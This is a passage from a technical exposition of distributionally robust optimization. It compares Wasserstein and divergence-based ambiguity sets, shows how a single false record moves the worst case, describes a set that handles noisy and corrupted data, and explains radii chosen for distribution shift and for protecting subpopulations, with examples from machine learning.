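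The drawback is that the radius w depends on the dimension d of the outcome. For d above 2, Liu and colleagues quote a bound of the form Ce^(−cNw^d) on the probability that the ball does not contain the true distribution, where N is the number of observations. At a fixed confidence level, w shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so with ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many observations. As with phi-divergences, a much smaller radius can be enough if the aim is only to bound the cost.

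For a small radius, a phi-divergence ball adds a margin to the sample mean cost that is proportional to the cost's standard deviation, while a Wasserstein ball adds one proportional to how steeply the cost changes with the outcome. Consider a seller who pays h for each unsold unit and b for each unit of unmet demand, where b is at least h and demand has no upper limit. For every order quantity, the worst-case cost over a Wasserstein ball of radius w is the sample mean cost plus bw, so the seller orders the same amount as under the sample average approximation, whatever the radius. A phi-divergence ball would generally change the order.

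Shen and colleagues use a small planning example to show that the worst case in a Wasserstein ball can greatly increase the probability of a rare scenario. Demand for electricity is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, with probabilities 0.35, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.01. With a radius of w = 0.15, the worst case moves 0.075 of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. This raises the rare scenario's probability from 1 to 8.5 per cent, which is possible because the Wasserstein distance limits how much probability moves and how far, but not the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ.

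They report that their weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and D(p‖q), with the same weights as in their planning study, reduces the rare scenario's worst-case probability to 4.79 per cent with all other settings unchanged. But the distribution they report has a weighted distance of only 0.040 and is the exact worst case for that radius. At a radius of 0.15, the combined set would raise the rare scenario's probability to about 10 per cent, more than the Wasserstein ball does. The improvement in this example therefore comes from the smaller radius.

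The sum also differs from smoothing in which scenarios p can include. In Shen and colleagues' set, p itself must have a finite divergence from q, so it can assign probability only to observed scenarios. The smoothed set applies the divergence after the sample has been adjusted, so p can include new scenarios.

### One false record

Suppose one of the ten expensive outcomes in the running example was entered as 200 instead of 50. A's sample mean rises from 8 to 9.5, which is below 11, so the sample average approximation still chooses A. At the one-sided radius of 0.0135, however, A's worst case over the KL ball rises from 10.56 to 13.99, so the decision maker switches to B.

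The false record raises the worst case more than twice as much as it raises the mean, because the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(cᵢ/λ). With λ near 187, the record's weight grows from 1 to 2.7 per cent, and the record accounts for almost 40 per cent of the worst-case cost. The modified chi-squared ball, whose weights grow linearly with the cost, is only slightly less sensitive. It gives the record a weight of 2.3 per cent, and its worst case is 13.41.

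The false cost's weight in this KL ball cannot exceed 3.0 per cent, however large the cost is. Raising the radius to 0.02996 raises that limit to 4.3 per cent, so a larger ρ makes the problem worse. Optimising for the *best* distribution in the set instead gives high-cost records less weight, but it offers no protection against genuine high costs. Kuhn and colleagues note that this approach recovers many estimators from robust statistics, the field that studies how to limit the influence of outliers.

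### A set for noisy and corrupted records

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, treat wrong records as a reason why the predicted cost may be too low. They assume that the data arise in three steps. The true distribution produces a clean sample, measurement noise then moves each record by a limited amount, and finally an adversary replaces up to a fraction γ of the records with arbitrary ones. Their ambiguity set reverses these steps. It contains p if there is a possible clean sample q′ such that

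- all but a fraction γ of the probability in q lies within the noise bound of its place in q′;
- D(q′‖p) ≤ ρ.

The first condition is a version of the Lévy–Prokhorov distance with separate parameters for the noise bound and the fraction. The second gives a Burg ball, although Bennouna and Van Parys call the divergence Kullback–Leibler. The noise bound protects against imprecise measurements, γ against records that carry no information, and ρ against sampling error. More data allow a smaller ρ, but the other two parameters must stay the same, because a larger sample from the same source is just as noisy and corrupted.

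The worst case is easy to compute in two stages. The first stage raises each record's cost to the highest cost within the noise bound, then sets the lowest fraction γ of these costs to the highest possible cost. The second stage computes the ordinary Burg worst case around this altered sample, which needs only the search over α from the dual formula.

For decision A, suppose there is no noise and up to 2 per cent of the records may be false. The first stage changes the frequencies from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.58, 0.30, 0.12).

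| Protection | Predicted cost of A |
|---|---|
| None | 8.00 |
| False records only (γ = 0.02, ρ = 0) | 9.00 |
| Sampling error only (γ = 0, ρ = 0.0135) | 10.71 |
| Both | 11.88 |

Neither protection alone changes the decision, but together they lead to B.

If the noise and corruption stay strictly within their limits, the probability that any decision's cost exceeds its predicted cost is at most a constant times e^(−ρN). Under mild conditions, no method with the same guarantee can predict lower costs. If corruption changes the distribution before sampling, rather than the sample afterwards, the two conditions apply in the opposite order. *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data (2021)* studies noise alone, partly because decisions based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be fragile when later data come from a different distribution.

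This set keeps the false record of 200. If 200 is the highest possible cost and γ = 0.01, the first stage also changes one of the lowest recorded costs to 200, which raises A's predicted cost from 9.5 to 11.5 even at ρ = 0. The bound remains valid, because a false high cost only makes it more conservative. Bennouna and Van Parys argue that discarding outliers is sound only under an assumption about the true distribution, such as normality or a bounded variance. Without such an assumption, a record of 200 may be the only warning of a real danger. A decision maker who can check the record should do that first, since no choice of γ or ρ can establish whether it is a typing error or a real disaster.

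They tested the set on portfolios of 100 stocks. For each method, they trained 2,000 candidate settings on the first 80 per cent of a 90-day period and kept the one with the highest mean return on the rest. The table gives results for 30-day returns, averaged over ten trials, each tested on the following 60 days.

| Method | Mean return | Mean of the worst 20% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
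| Combined set | +0.95% | −11.66% | 10.41% |
| Mean and conditional value-at-risk | +0.15% | −11.53% | 9.53% |
| Wasserstein ball | −0.08% | −11.26% | 9.25% |
| Mean and variance | −0.77% | −12.57% | 9.56% |
| Burg ball | −1.09% | −14.02% | 10.40% |

The combined set had the highest mean return, and the Burg ball did worst on both the mean and the worst returns. But this ranking is weak evidence, because neighbouring 30-day returns overlap almost completely. Each training period covers only about four separate 30-day periods, and all the tests together about a dozen. With a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the mean of a dozen returns has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap in mean return between the first and last methods.

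### A radius for a changed distribution

A radius of order 1/N cannot protect against a lasting change in the distribution, because the ambiguity set shrinks around the old distribution as past data accumulate. Suppose the data come from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but future outcomes will follow (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), at a Kullback–Leibler distance of 0.0183. With 100 observations, the m − 1 rule gives a radius of 0.02996, so a KL ball around the old distribution happens to include the new one. With more than 163 observations at the same frequencies, the ball excludes it.

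Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish good performance on the distribution that produced the data, which suits a radius that shrinks like 1/N, from robustness to a shift in that distribution, which requires a fixed radius. With a fixed radius, the worst-case expected cost is an upper bound on the expected cost under every distribution within that radius of the original one.

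Sampling error still adds to the shift. For smooth divergences and small radii, √ρ behaves like a distance, so the square roots of the two radii add up. To cover a shift of 0.0183 as well as the sampling error allowed by the m − 1 rule, the KL radius has to be about

(√0.0183 + √(2.996/N))².

This is 0.095 for 100 observations, 0.036 for 1,000 and 0.023 for 10,000. It approaches 0.0183 instead of zero.

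The confidence rules do not determine the size of the shift, so it has to come from another source. One option is to measure how much the distribution changed between earlier periods or places, but sampling error inflates that measurement. With three scenarios and 100 observations in each of two years, the divergence between the two sets of frequencies averages about 0.02, as large as the shift in this example, even if the distribution did not change.

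### Protection for subpopulations

Another way to choose the radius is to decide which subpopulations the decision should protect. Suppose the data describe a whole population with distribution q, and p is the distribution in a subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction a of it. Then each scenario is at most 1/a times as common in the subpopulation as in the population, so pᵢ/qᵢ ≤ 1/a. Conversely, any distribution p that satisfies this bound is the distribution of some possible subpopulation of that size.

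Duchi and Namkoong express the condition as a ball of radius

ρ = log(1/a)

for the limiting Rényi divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio pᵢ/qᵢ. Its worst-case expected cost is the conditional value-at-risk of the worst fraction a of costs. The link is exact only for this divergence, and they describe a precise link for general phi-divergence balls as challenging.

A one-sided link is easy to derive, however. The ratios lie between 0 and 1/a, and their q-weighted average is 1. Since φ is convex, it lies below the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1/a. Averaging over the scenarios gives

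I(p, q) ≤ aφ(1/a) + (1 − a)φ(0).

A ball with this radius contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share a of the population. The table gives the result for a = 1/2 in the running example.

| Set | Radius for share a | Radius for a = 0.5 | Worst-case cost of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Rényi ball | log(1/a) | 0.69 | 16.0 |
| Modified chi-squared ball | 1/a − 1 | 1 | 22.7 |
| KL ball | log(1/a) | 0.69 | 30.6 |
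| Variation ball | 2(1 − a) | 1 | 33.0 |

All four sets protect the same subpopulations, but the last three also contain distributions that no subpopulation of that size could have. If protecting subpopulations is the only aim, the conditional value-at-risk gives the lowest valid bound. A Burg ball cannot protect all of these subpopulations, whatever its radius, because φ(0) is infinite and a subpopulation may lack some scenarios.

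The confidence radii give minorities little protection. By the same formula, a KL ball with ρ = 0.02996 is guaranteed to contain a subpopulation only if that subpopulation makes up at least 97 per cent of the whole. Covering every group with a share of one tenth requires a radius of log 10 = 2.30, the value at which A's worst case reaches 50.

A population can also change because newcomers join it. Chen and colleagues model this as contamination, in which a fraction ε of the future distribution is arbitrary and the rest follows the old distribution. Each old scenario then keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its probability, so D(q‖p) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε)). A Burg ball of that radius therefore covers any group of newcomers that makes up at most a fraction ε of the future population, including people whose outcomes never appeared in the data. KL balls instead suit a future population that is part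 of the old one.

Protection against a fixed shift also takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that if φ grows like tᵏ, the excess worst-case cost of the learned decision shrinks roughly like N^(−1/2) for k of 2 or more, but only like N^(−(k−1)/k) for k between 1 and 2. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. At k = 1.5 the rate is N^(−1/3), so halving the excess cost takes eight times as many observations, compared with four times when k is 2 or more.

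### Evidence from machine learning

In 2018, Hu and coauthors showed that if the cost is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the most accurate classifier on the original distribution also has the lowest worst-case error over a phi-divergence ball. The two-group argument for chance constraints also applies here, so a lower ordinary error rate always gives a lower worst-case rate, unless the worst case has already reached 100 per cent. Robust training can produce a different classifier only because it uses a smoother cost, which also measures how badly wrong a prediction is.

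Duchi and Namkoong used such a loss in a simulation with 100 training examples, five features and one label in ten flipped. They fixed ρ at 0.5 in the Cressie–Read scaling. For θ = 2 this equals a modified chi-squared radius of 1, which is enough to cover any subpopulation that makes up half of the data. They then rotated the true boundary between the classes and measured the average loss on new data. Ordinary training had the lowest loss without rotation. Under large rotations the order reversed, and θ = 1.5, the most conservative of the three divergences, had the lowest loss.

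In a regression with 2,000 examples, the relationship between the features and the response was different in 5 per cent of cases. The radii ranged from 0.001 to 4.5, which for θ = 2 guarantees protection for subpopulations making up from 99.8 down to 10 per cent of the population. Larger radii lowered the 90th percentile of the loss and slightly raised the average loss.

A user has to choose ρ before seeing the shift, and Duchi and Namkoong propose two heuristics for this. In the first, the user sorts the training data by the response, divides them into five equal groups, holds out a fifth of each and trains on the rest. The user then keeps the ρ and θ with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. In the second, the user tunes both parameters on a small extra data set from a subpopulation known to do worse than average. In their simulations, both heuristics led to good results for the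 worst subpopulation, with moderately worse average performance. Neither guarantees protection against shifts unlike those in the held-out groups, and the first assumes that extreme responses are a reasonable stand-in for the groups that matter.

A ball over the joint distribution of features and responses can also guard against groups that are not meaningful. In the simulation with flipped labels, a tenth of the examples are flipped. A set that covers every subpopulation of that size therefore includes one in which every label is wrong, and a good classifier must do badly on it. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures (2020)* avoids this by considering only shifts in the features and keeping the relationship between features and responses fixed, so the worst case is over groups of people or situations rather than groups selected for their errors.

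In the comment-classification test by Chen and colleagues, methods that were given the groups did far better on the worst group than a chi-squared ball did, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice. A decision maker who can name the groups at risk should therefore use that knowledge directly and rely on a ball mainly for unidentified groups.
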